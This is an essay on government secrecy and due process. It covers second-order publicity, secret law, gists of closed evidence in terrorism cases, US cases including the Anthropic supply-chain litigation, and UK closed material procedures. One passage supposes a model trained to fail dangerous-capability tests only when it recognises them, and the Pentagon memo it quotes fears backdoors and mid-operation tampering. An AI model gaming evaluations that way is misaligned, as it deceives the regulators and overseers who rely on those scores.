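In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson's central idea is that voters who can't inspect a secret can still keep some control by debating and approving the rules for secrecy, such as who may classify a document and for how long. He called this second-order publicity. He also held that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons against it, though *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) objects that it isn't obvious which values he meant. One likely answer is that voters sometimes choose policies that need secrecy. If they want undercover agents to catch spies, publishing the agents' names would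 undermine that policy.

People can approve only what they can roughly foresee. Pozen notes that Americans expect the government to hide the identities of undercover agents, and have in effect accepted this. But during the Second World War they had no reason to expect that the government was conducting radiation experiments on human subjects, so their support for wartime secrecy did not mean they approved of the experiments.

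Pozen explains the difference using the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between deep and shallow secrets. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders can't check or influence what the group does. It is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can partly guess what it is. For example, an agency's unpublished photographs of prisoner abuse are a shallow secret if the agency admits it has them, and a deep secret if nobody outside the agency suspects they exist.

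Most secrets fall between these extremes. Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know about it, how varied they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a CIA assassination plot makes the secret less deep even if the public hears nothing, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may object.

Deep secrecy prevents contestation altogether. Pozen accepts that deep secrecy can still be useful, because even a vague announcement might ruin a plan such as the assassination plot. But a regulator that takes a product off the market can't hide the removal and has little reason to try. The classified AI threshold is a fairly shallow secret, because a published order provides for it. An assessment that officials never mention to the developer is a much deeper secret.

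### Who oversees the secret overseer?

Sagar argues that a judge or expert panel checking files the public can't read would also have to work in secret, probably with ex parte review, in which the judge hears only one side. Interested groups would try to capture this "secrecy regulator" because its decisions would have political consequences, and citizens could not tell whether those groups had succeeded. A second secret body to watch the first would raise the same doubt.

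Sagar wrote this before Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 about surveillance by the National Security Agency. Americans then learned that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the programmes, and many criticised the court itself. Sagar took this to confirm that a secret overseer eventually loses public trust.

One reply is to use several overseers with different loyalties. Capturing a court, a congressional committee and a rival agency is harder than capturing one panel. But all three may depend on the same agency for their information, and the public still has to trust that they are independent.

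Another reply is to publish the overseer's work later. Since 2015, US law has required officials to review every surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. Judges who expect critics to read their opinions later have a reason to be careful now. Later publication doesn't help a company that needs an answer this year, though, and the officials who review the opinions belong to the executive branch.

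A better reply is to reduce what the overseer decides in secret. From 2006, the surveillance court secretly interpreted a public statute to allow bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. When this became public, Congress objected, and in 2015 it changed the law so that the records stay with the telephone companies. To do this, Congress needed to know the court's interpretation but not the names of suspected spies. If an overseer applies public rules to secret facts, outsiders can check the rules and have to trust the overseer only about the facts.

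Sagar can answer that the public learned of the interpretation only because Snowden broke the law. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013) reports his conclusion that institutions can't be trusted to "watch the watchers" and that whistleblowing is the best check available. But he has serious doubts about whistleblowing, and according to Inside Story, he worries that leakers may have partisan motives and that leaking undermines the rule of law. Noden (2016), in *Politics*, notes that he would accept a leak only under three conditions, including that it must not threaten public safety disproportionately. That condition is especially restrictive for hazard information. A whistleblower could reveal that a regulator had ignored its own limit, but could not safely publish the attack code needed to show that a test was wrong.

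### Which jobs can a smaller audience do?

Reasons can improve accuracy even when few people read them. Secrecy may even help, since experts who aren't trying to impress the public can admit doubts and change their minds. Who reads the reasons matters more than how many people do. A superior may share the writer's assumptions. A judge can spot a gap in the logic but may miss a technical error, and tends to ask whether a decision was lawful when the public might care more about whether it was right. A committee brings a wider range of views but usually relies on the agency's briefing. A cleared critic who knows the subject and has time to study the file is the most likely to find a technical mistake.

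Deterring abuse takes power as well as knowledge. A judge who can refuse a warrant or a committee that can cut a budget gives officials a reason to behave, even without understanding every detail. A critic with security clearance may understand everything but still deter nobody unless the official has to answer the criticism or the critic can take it to someone with authority. Superiors deter abuses by their subordinates, but not their own. President George W. Bush told the journalist Bob Woodward that he didn't feel he owed anybody an explanation. An internal duty to give reasons is weakest against someone at the top who thinks like that.

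Secret reasons can also guide future conduct, but only inside government. Deeks points out that subordinates carry out an order better when they know its purpose, and that officials can predict later decisions from earlier reasons.

Deeks describes only a substitute for the explanation owed to the person affected. This substitute is "transitive trust", in which the person trusts a court or Congress to assess the reasons on their behalf. Such trust may be reasonable if the court has a record of ruling against the government, but the person who lost still gets no explanation.

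### A secret rule and a secret case

Manes observes that people readily accept a sealed search warrant but would not accept a secret law governing searches. The warrant applies public law to one suspect, who might destroy evidence if warned. Such a secret law would leave the public unsure when the police may enter a home.

A secret rule is harder to defend than a secret application of a rule because it can affect many people for years, and an error in it recurs in every case. People also can't adjust their conduct to it. Voters can't approve it in advance, so Thompson's defence no longer works unless a public rule clearly authorises officials to make secret ones. Publishing a general rule is also usually safer than publishing a case file, since the rule need not mention informants, suspects or methods of attack.

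The boundary isn't always clear, because officials can publish a law while keeping its interpretation secret. Anyone could read the statute behind the telephone programme, but almost nobody could have guessed how the court interpreted it. An interpretation that settles many later cases functions as a rule, so the same objections apply to it.

Manes considers a secret law worse the more it affects people outside government, the less anyone could foresee it, the less detail officials disclose about it, and the longer and deeper the secrecy is. By these measures, a secret instruction about how spies store their files is fairly harmless, but a secret limit that can keep a product off the market is much worse, even if everyone knows the limit exists.

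Pozen doubts that secret laws are ever very deep secrets, since the officials who enforce them have to know them. The officials' knowledge gives some protection against a rule they would find shocking, but it does little for the people subject to the rule, who are the ones with a reason to challenge it.

### Would a published threshold invite gaming?

The best argument for a secret rule is that people who know where a limit lies can stay just below it while remaining dangerous. In Rudesill's version, which concerns surveillance, some targets will evade monitoring if they know what the government may monitor. For an AI model or a chemical, the worry is that a company will design its product to fall just below the limit. A secret limit might also make companies more cautious, because they wouldn't know how close to it they could safely go.

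For a regulated product, staying below the limit is often what the regulator wants. If a company passes a test by making its model really worse at hacking, the rule has worked. It fails when the score falls but the danger doesn't, for instance because the company has trained the model to fail only when it recognises a test. In that case the measurement is at fault, and frequently changing the secret tasks is a more direct fix than hiding the limit.

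A regulator can also encourage caution openly. If it wants models to score no more than 40%, it can publish 40% as the limit. If it instead hides a limit somewhere between 40% and 60%, careful companies will stop at 40% while reckless ones risk 55%, so the secrecy restricts careful companies most.

A secret limit is also hard to keep from companies that deal with the regulator often. Suppose the limit is a score somewhere between 0 and 100%, and a developer can estimate its models' scores and choose how capable to make each one. Each approval or refusal can then halve the range where the limit might lie, so five decisions narrow it to 100/2⁵, or about 3 percentage points. In practice, scores are noisy and models are expensive to build, but large companies would still learn the limit sooner than newcomers.

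Governments often prefer to publish a limit and punish evasion. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid a report. The limit is still public, and Congress has made it a crime to split deposits for this purpose.

The argument for secrecy succeeds when the number reveals a weakness in the state's defences. If a sensor at a port can't detect less than a certain amount of nuclear material, publishing that amount would let smugglers stay below it. But even then officials can disclose that a secret rule exists and who made it. Rudesill proposes "bell ringers", public notices of each new secret law that don't reveal its contents, so that citizens can ask Congress to review it. He would also make secret laws expire or become public after a fairly short period, such as four years, and would not let them create new crimes.

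## How much must the party affected be told?

A company that learns from a public notice that a secret rule exists knows there is something to challenge, but not how to challenge it. European judges have faced the same problem in terrorism cases. Some require the state to give the affected party an irreducible minimum of disclosure, however good its reasons for secrecy. The state usually does this by providing a gist, a summary of the secret evidence that lets the party answer the case. American courts start from whether the evidence is classified. The two approaches can lead to very different results for a company whose product a regulator has blocked because of a secret test.

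### From indefinite detention to a lost job

After the attacks of September 2001, the UK Parliament let the Home Secretary detain, without charge or a release date, foreign nationals whom he suspected of terrorism but could not deport. In A and Others v United Kingdom (February 2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much these men had needed to know. A special tribunal had upheld their detention partly on closed material, which is evidence shown to the judge but not to the affected party. Special advocates had argued for the men in the closed hearings. The court accepted that the state could withhold some evidence, but it found that a special advocate could do little for a client who knew too little to give instructions. It held that a hearing was unfair if the case disclosed to the detainee consisted only of general assertions and the tribunal relied solely or decisively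 on closed material.

The court then applied this test to each man. An allegation that someone attended a particular training camp between stated dates was specific enough, because he could offer an alibi or an innocent reason for being there without knowing who had reported him. One man had seen evidence of large sums moving through his bank account, and another had seen evidence that he raised money by fraud. But neither had seen the evidence connecting the money to terrorism, so neither could answer the part of the case that justified locking him up. Both won, as did two men who had received only general allegations.

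Four months later, in AF (No 3), the House of Lords applied the same minimum to control orders, which imposed curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet. The Court of Appeal had held that no irreducible minimum existed. Lord Phillips said that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, however strong the secret case against them, but need not be told the sources or details of the evidence. Officials therefore cannot avoid this disclosure by arguing that a suspect could not have answered the evidence anyway. Lord Hoffmann thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control-order system, but considered himself bound to follow it.

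The Supreme Court lowered the minimum in Tariq v Home Office (2011). The Home Office had withdrawn an immigration officer's security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in an investigation into a plot to bomb aircraft. Nobody suggested that the officer, Kashif Tariq, had joined the plot, but the Home Office worried that someone might put pressure on him. He sued for discrimination, and the court held, with only Lord Kerr dissenting, that he had no automatic right to a gist. Tariq stood to lose a job and a claim for compensation, not his liberty. He had also started the case himself, so if the Home Office refused to reveal its evidence, it could not simply lift a restriction and would have had to concede the claim.

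The EU's Court of Justice raised the minimum again in ZZ (2013), which concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived in Britain with his British wife and their children. The Home Secretary barred him from returning. A tribunal dismissed his appeal and gave its reasons for considering him a threat only in a closed judgment. The EU judges held that he must in any event be told the essence of the grounds. They allowed more secrecy for the evidence, because disclosing it might endanger a person's life or reveal how investigators work. The state also had to prove that secrecy was necessary. If it failed and still refused to disclose the material, the national court had to decide the case on the disclosed material alone. The court took a related approach to people on sanctions lists in the Kadi cases.

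In these cases, the minimum a person must be told broadly depends on what they could lose. That is a sensible way to decide how much risk of error to accept, but what the person needs to know in order to reply doesn't depend on the stakes. A man accused of visiting a training camp needs the place and the dates whether he faces prison or dismissal. When judges lower the minimum, they accept a less reliable hearing because a mistake would do less harm.

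Companies can sometimes claim the higher standard of disclosure. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal applied AF (No 3) to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial market. The bank had no personal liberty at stake, but the order threatened its whole British business.

### What American law offers a company

The leading American case for companies is Ralls v CFIUS (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, close to airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials who screen foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had made its case to the committee without learning what evidence the objection was based on. The D.C. Circuit held that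 the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. It ruled that the company was entitled to notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

The D.C. Circuit did not require the government to show Ralls anything classified. Unlike the European minimum, which depends on what a person needs in order to answer, the minimum in Ralls depends on what officials have chosen to classify. If an agency classifies every document that matters, a company can receive everything the ruling requires and still learn nothing useful. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, required more in Al Haramain, first decided in 2011. The Treasury had frozen a charity's assets, and the court held that it should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence. The court also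 found, however, that the charity would have lost anyway.

The Supreme Court avoided this question in TikTok v Garland (January 2025). Congress had required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell it or lose access to the American market. Government lawyers filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not read. The justices upheld the law based only on the public record, which showed how much data TikTok collected on some 170 million American users and that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand it over. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that he was pleased the court had not considered the secret filings, because such evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

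TikTok's case was unusually easy to argue in public because anyone could study the app and the Chinese law, and the only uncertain step was predicting what China would do. When an agency blocks an AI model because of its score on a classified test, however, the central fact is secret.

A case about drones came closer to that situation. The Defense Secretary had put DJI, a Chinese drone maker, on a public list of Chinese military companies and sent it a report giving his reasons. He had blacked out all the text under one heading, "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". A trial judge upheld that finding using facts from the rest of the report. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, reversed that part of the ruling in August. Courts must judge an agency by the reasons it gave, and a judge who had not read the hidden passage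 could not know whether those facts were among them. The trial judge may now read the classified record and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

DJI lost its constitutional claim, however. On the theory it argued, a company has no right to due process unless the government has largely shut it out of its line of business, and DJI still led the world market. An AI developer might have the same difficulty if the only consequence of having its model designated as dangerous is early government access. Even when a company is told the basis for a finding, it still needs evidence to rebut it. DJI failed to overturn the finding that it received help from the Chinese state, although the Secretary had inferred this from a published news article about subsidies open to 1,636 recognised technology centres. DJI could see the weak point in this inference, but it offered only its lawyers'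 denial, and Garcia held that this was not enough.

### The Anthropic supply-chain cases

The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months before the export ban on Fable 5. The decision led to two long court cases about what a company should be told and when. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms of use that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses.

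Judge Rita Lin set out what followed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the label on social media, called the decision "final", and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

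Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| What the company receives | No prior hearing under the statute; officials must consult, make a written finding and tell Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which the Secretary may delay if the need is urgent |
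| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic, 25 September 2026 |

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had explained the government's fear in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected to Anthropic's statements to the press and to its questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation.

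The formal notice that Anthropic received on 4 March did not include this memo. The notice largely repeated the wording of the statute, stating that Anthropic's products presented a supply-chain risk and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic sued on 9 March. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received Hegseth's written determination on 19 March.

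Anthropic could answer the technical allegation once it could read it. It gave evidence that a Claude model does not change after the Pentagon installs it, and that Anthropic cannot then alter it or switch it off. Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies also test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered no contrary evidence. Lin's order for the Northern District of California records that by the summer the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government still claimed that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

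Judges in Washington were more willing to accept distrust as a reason. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label during the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This kind of reason is hard to contest even when the government states it openly, because although Anthropic could show that it had no backdoor, no developer can show that its model is fully predictable.

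Lin, who had already blocked the label under the older statute in March, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and Michael had emailed on 4 March to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the label took effect, since the government had shown no urgency to justify skipping one. She found the decision arbitrary too, and the record did not mention any less intrusive measure the Pentagon had considered. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

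A month later, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 statute. It held that the Pentagon had ample grounds to fear that Claude would refuse tasks, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model that had stopped government users before. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not think the absence of a backdoor settled the matter, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The majority also did not find retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its argument that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in 2025 despite the company's years of public advocacy, and acted against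 it only when the contract talks failed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, points out in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that she thought the majority had turned any contractor who openly enforces unwelcome restrictions into a security risk. The two rulings are compatible because the majority did not object to Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

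The courts also disagreed about the late disclosure. Lin held that the Pentagon's procedural errors, which it conceded, had harmed Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority thought any failure to give advance notice under the 2018 law was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting papers on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. This reasoning has some merit, since a hearing on arguments that an official has already rejected may achieve nothing. But Hegseth had publicly called the decision final before Michael wrote the memo justifying it, so his refusal in June is weak evidence that he would have ignored the same arguments in February, before he had committed himself. The UK Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in Osborn, a case about prisoners' hearings.

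Delay mattered more than secrecy in this dispute. Lin called the four-page memo the government's entire rationale and quoted it in a public order. The D.C. Circuit took most of its account of the Pentagon's reasons from the same memo. The litigation therefore does not settle what Anthropic could have demanded if Michael had relied on a classified test.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The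 case was still open in mid-November.

### Three gists of one finding

The invented regulator that blocked a model for solving 124 of 200 secret hacking tasks, against a limit of half, could describe its finding to the developer in several ways. The shortest would be a bare allegation:

> We have assessed your model and concluded that it poses an unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks.

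The developer can dispute the regulator's legal powers and propose a milder remedy. It can also submit its own safety tests, but it has to guess which ability caused the concern. If the regulator was worried about attacks on networks, evidence about computer viruses would not address that concern. This gist resembles the notice that Anthropic received on 4 March and would fail the test in AF (No 3).

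A fuller gist could give the rule, the result and the conditions of the test:

> Our limit is 50% on a set of 200 hacking tasks. On 3 May your model solved 124. We tested it with its safeguards switched off and allowed ten attempts at each task.

Now the developer can object that customers will never use the model without safeguards, or that allowing ten attempts exaggerates what the model can do reliably. It can run its own tasks under the same conditions and report a much lower score. If it retrained the model after 3 May, it can say the regulator tested an old version. But it still can't tell what kind of task pushed the score over the limit, or why the regulator thinks a score of 62% would lead to real harm.

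The third gist adds the categories, the scores and the inference:

> Your model solved 63 of 70 tasks in finding flaws in source code, 42 of 60 in writing attacks on known flaws, 14 of 40 in taking over a simulated company network, and 5 of 30 in hiding from defenders. We believe unskilled criminals could use it to attack systems whose owners have not yet installed patches.

The developer can point out that defenders also need to find flaws in code. Without that category, the model solved 61 of 130 tasks, or 47%, which is below the limit. The regulator might reply that many attacks begin with finding flaws, and that the average would still be 53% if the four categories were weighted equally. The two sides can then argue about what the test should measure without discussing any particular task.

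Stating the inference also lets the developer propose a narrower remedy. If the regulator says the danger comes from slow repairs, the developer can argue that delaying the release or filtering requests for attack code would be enough. Some of the men in A and Others had seen the evidence about money but not its supposed link to terrorism. A developer would be in a similar position if the regulator disclosed every score but kept its reasoning secret.

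Even the third gist won't help the developer find a badly marked task, but a special advocate could use it to decide where to look. If all the scoring errors were in the attack-writing category, 24 of those 42 successes would have to be false to bring the total down to the limit. Someone with access to the tasks could check a sample of the 42 quite quickly.

### When the gist is dangerous

Officials object that a summary can reveal what they need to protect. In a terrorism case, a suspect who learns that he discussed explosives at a particular meeting may remember that only three people were there and work out which of them informed on him. Similarly, if a regulator reports that a model broke into one manufacturer's hospital equipment, readers learn which equipment has an unrepaired flaw. A developer that submits many models could also compare their category scores and gradually learn what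 the test contains.

This objection applies most strongly to specific details, which a gist can often leave out. The regulator could replace the manufacturer's name with "medical equipment". It could also round the scores. Suppose it gives the total of 124 but says only that the model solved 90% of the 70 flaw-finding tasks, to the nearest 10%. That means between 60 and 66 tasks, so the model must have solved between 58 and 64 of the other 130. That is less than half, so the developer can still make its main argument. The regulator can also send the gist to the developer in confidence, which means far fewer people would see it than if it were published.

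Sometimes no safe gist exists. A model might discover a type of attack that experts had thought impossible, and merely disclosing this would show attackers that the search is worthwhile. Under the ZZ ruling, the developer would still have to be told the essence of the grounds, which in this case is the hazardous information itself. A gist vague enough to be safe would be no more useful to the developer than the bare allegation.

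### Making the state choose

Courts can make the state choose between disclosing what the judge decides the affected party needs to know and giving up its reliance on that evidence. If the remaining evidence doesn't justify the decision, the court overturns it. After AF (No 3), the Home Secretary revoked the control orders on two of the three men in the case because he would not make the required disclosure. American criminal courts do something similar under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Prosecutors can offer a summary in place of secret evidence. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and they still refuse to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charges.

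The choice puts the burden of secrecy on the official, who is the only one able to reduce it. An official who will lose the case without a gist has a reason to write a good one and to ask whether the material needs to be secret. The decision can sometimes also be defended without the secret evidence. The American government won the TikTok case without its classified filings, and a regulator might justify a block with published tests or the developer's own results.

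A strict rule that the state must disclose its evidence or stop relying on it causes difficulty when the secret evidence is essential and correct. After the Home Secretary revoked a control order, the police could still watch the suspect, but a regulator that lifts a block on a downloadable AI model cannot recall the copies. The rule is also a problem in damages claims such as Tariq, where the state may have to pay someone who doesn't deserve it. It therefore suits measures that the state can safely lift and later reimpose, but is risky for hazards that spread.

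For those hazards, a time limit would be better than an exemption. The regulator could block a model for 90 days on evidence that the developer has not seen. That would often be long enough to repair the flaws that make the evidence dangerous. After that, the regulator would have to give the developer the essence of its case or lift the block, unless a judge who had read the file found that even the essence was still too dangerous to disclose. The European court demanded so much disclosure in the detained men's case partly because they were detained for so long, which supports treating longer measures more strictly. The 2018 supply-chain statute also limits how long notice can be delayed, though it sets no number of days. The Secretary may delay notice only temporarily and must give it as soon as practicable once he has dealt with the emergency.

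## How does a closed material procedure work, and where does it fail?

Even a good gist leaves out some evidence, and someone other than the officials who rely on that evidence has to test it. British courts give this job to special advocates in a closed material procedure (CMP), which lets one side rely on evidence that it withholds from the other side and its lawyers. Parliament first allowed CMPs in 1997 for some immigration appeals, and later for control orders and a few other counter-terrorism measures. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended them to all kinds of civil cases in the higher courts.

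### What happened before 2013

Previously, the government could protect a secret document in an ordinary civil case only by claiming public interest immunity (PII). Under PII, a minister certifies that disclosure would harm the public interest, and the judge weighs that harm against the needs of justice. If the minister wins, the judge has to decide the case as if the document did not exist.

Excluding secret evidence from a trial can hurt either side. A man who sues MI5 for complicity in torture may lose the one document that proves his claim, or MI5 may lose the document that refutes it. Some claims can't go to trial at all. In Carnduff v Rock (2001), the Court of Appeal stopped a police informer from suing for payment because a fair trial would have exposed how the police used his information. Ten years later, the Supreme Court held in Al Rawi that only Parliament, not the courts, could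 create a closed procedure for damages claims.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the 2013 Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), which sets out the government's argument for the Act. Ministers said they had to settle claims they might have won, because their defence depended on secrets. They also argued that the money might go to terrorists and that the public never learned whether the allegations were true. Kenneth Clarke, the minister in charge of the bill, said it would close "a damaging gap in the rule of law".

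UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012) reports that fifty special advocates, most of the lawyers who knew closed hearings best, responded that the government had still not made its case. One reason to prefer PII is that the government cannot use evidence it withholds, which gives it the same incentive to disclose as the choice it faced after AF (No 3). Under a CMP, it can keep the evidence secret and still win with it. Ministers could answer that the incentive had not produced any openness, since even supporters of PII often said that judges had never ordered the disclosure of national security material under the balancing test.

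### From application to judgment

Abu Faraj al-Libi's current case against the British government shows the early stages of a closed material procedure. Al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, says that in 2005 and 2006 MI5 and MI6 sent questions for American interrogators to ask him while he was being tortured in secret CIA prisons. In May 2024 the government applied for a declaration, the court order that opens the way to closed evidence (Chamberlain 2026, *Al-Libi v Home Office*).

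A judge who considers such an application has to be satisfied that:

- the minister has considered claiming PII instead;
- a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, or could avoid doing so only through PII or a similar bar;
- a CMP would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice" in the case.

These conditions are not hard to meet. The secret material need not be central to the case, and the government need not show the judge all of it at this stage. Judges may refuse a declaration even when the conditions are met, but Ouseley found that none had done so. In al-Libi's case, both sides agreed to the declaration, and he had it within a week. The main limit is on subject matter, since a trade secret does not qualify unless disclosing it would damage national security.

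The Attorney General appoints the special advocate, but the excluded party almost always chooses one from a list of cleared lawyers. Al-Libi chose Tim Buley and Rachel Toney. The practice dates from 2005. Before then, some of the men Britain detained after 2001 had refused to deal with advocates picked by the government's law officers. Before an appointment, officials run a "taint check" to see whether the lawyer knows secrets from earlier cases that he or she might accidentally reveal to the new client.

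Until the government hands over the closed material, the advocate can talk freely with the client and the client's ordinary lawyers. After that, the client can still write to the advocate, but the advocate may only acknowledge the letter. The advocate needs the court's permission to say anything else to the client, and the government sees the proposed message and can object. When a client has two advocates, one sometimes delays reading the closed material to keep talking to the client, but the two can't discuss the material in the meantime.

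The government and the advocate then argue over what to disclose. The government gives the advocate the relevant material and marks what it wants to keep from the client. The advocate lists the passages that the client could safely see, and the government answers each point. They settle much of this by negotiation, and may black out a name, agree a gist, or send the client a question that points him towards an issue without revealing the evidence.

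The judge rules on whatever remains in dispute, but must let the government withhold any material whose disclosure would damage national security, however much it would help the client. The exception is the right to a fair trial, which can require the minimum disclosure set in AF (No 3). Courts have commonly held that this minimum does not apply to people who bring claims under the 2013 Act. If the judge orders disclosure, the government can still refuse, but the judge can then stop it from relying on the material or make it concede the point. The government told Ouseley that it had never refused.

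At trial, the client and the ordinary lawyers leave the room for the closed parts. The special advocate stays and can cross-examine witnesses, call evidence and make arguments. Afterwards the judge writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one for the government and the advocate. If the government thinks the open draft gives away a secret, it has five days to ask for changes. The rules give the advocate no matching right to ask for passages to be moved from the closed judgment to the open one, though judges do listen to such requests. Angus McCullough, one of the most experienced special advocates, wrote in UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) that some people lose without any idea why.

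A closed material procedure can take years. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) gives the dates for two people's claims of wrongful arrest against the Northern Ireland police. The police applied for a declaration in January 2016 and got it that October. They asked to withhold material in 2017, and the judge ruled on this request in 2021. The court dismissed both claims in spring 2025.

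### Do the advocates make a difference?

Special advocates can win disclosure of secret material. *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017) describes a family case in which they tested the secret material and the parties then received about 90% of it, by the judge's estimate. The advocates then cross-examined witnesses about the rest. In December 2025, Toney won a ruling on how widely the government had to search for documents about al-Libi.

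Toney's success depended partly on luck. She had also acted for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantanamo prisoner who had sued over similar treatment, and she still had the closed files from his case. She could therefore compare the government's searches in that case with the ones it now proposed. An advocate without that experience would have found it harder to know what was missing.

Special advocates can also ask whether the court needs a closed session at all. Outsiders can rarely judge this, but Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013) is an exception. The Treasury had made an order against the bank over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme, and the trial judge had upheld it in an open and a closed judgment. When the bank appealed to the Supreme Court, the Treasury wanted the justices to read the closed judgment. No statute expressly let them do so, but a majority decided they could, and the court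 held a short closed hearing. Lord Neuberger then wrote that nothing in the closed judgment could have affected the court's reasoning, let alone the result.

The bank won on points that its lawyers could argue openly. The Treasury had given it no chance to respond before making the order, and could not justify singling out one bank when other banks posed the same problem. One appeal can't show how often governments exaggerate the need for secrecy, and the closed evidence may have mattered more at the trial. But the case suggests that a judge can sensibly hear the open arguments about procedure and remedy first, and go into closed session only if they leave the case undecided. Lord Neuberger urged judges to look harder at requests for closed sessions in future.

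### Representing a client who cannot answer

The special advocates' most basic complaint is that they can't take instructions from their clients on the secret case. Chamberlain, who later became the judge in al-Libi's case, explained the problem in a 2012 newspaper article while he was a special advocate. He quoted Lord Bingham, a former senior judge, who compared the job to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". If the state alleged that Chamberlain's client had met a terrorist at a certain time, Chamberlain could not ask the client whether he was there, or why, so neither he nor the court would learn of an alibi.

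Advocates can ask permission to put a question to the client, but the request may reveal where they think the government's case is weak. Since 2016, government lawyers have been able to approve a message without a court hearing, and the two sides have worked out a confidential channel for some communications. These changes have helped somewhat, but advocates still cannot discuss the secret allegations freely with the client.

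Canada has a similar rule but tells judges to apply it more generously. It introduced special advocates in immigration security cases in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a system in which only the judge tested the secret evidence. An advocate who has read the file needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with anyone. In Harkat (2014), the Supreme Court told judges to take a liberal approach and refuse only if the government proves a real, not speculative, risk of harmful disclosure. An older Canadian body, the Security Intelligence Review Committee, was more flexible still, letting its cleared lawyers question a person again after reading the secret file, provided they revealed nothing secret.

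Like a gist, a question can reveal a secret. A lawyer can hide a question about one evening among twenty about other dates, which protects the source better than asking it alone, though not perfectly. The British rules allow approved questions, but the government's objections shape them.

### Failings that nobody designed

Other problems have more to do with time and money than with secrecy. In their 2011 response to the government's plans, nearly all the practising special advocates complained that the government persistently disclosed material late. This does more damage in a closed case than in an ordinary one. If a document moves from closed to open a few days before the hearing, the client has little time to answer it, and the advocate may have lost the chance to ask for anything else it points to.

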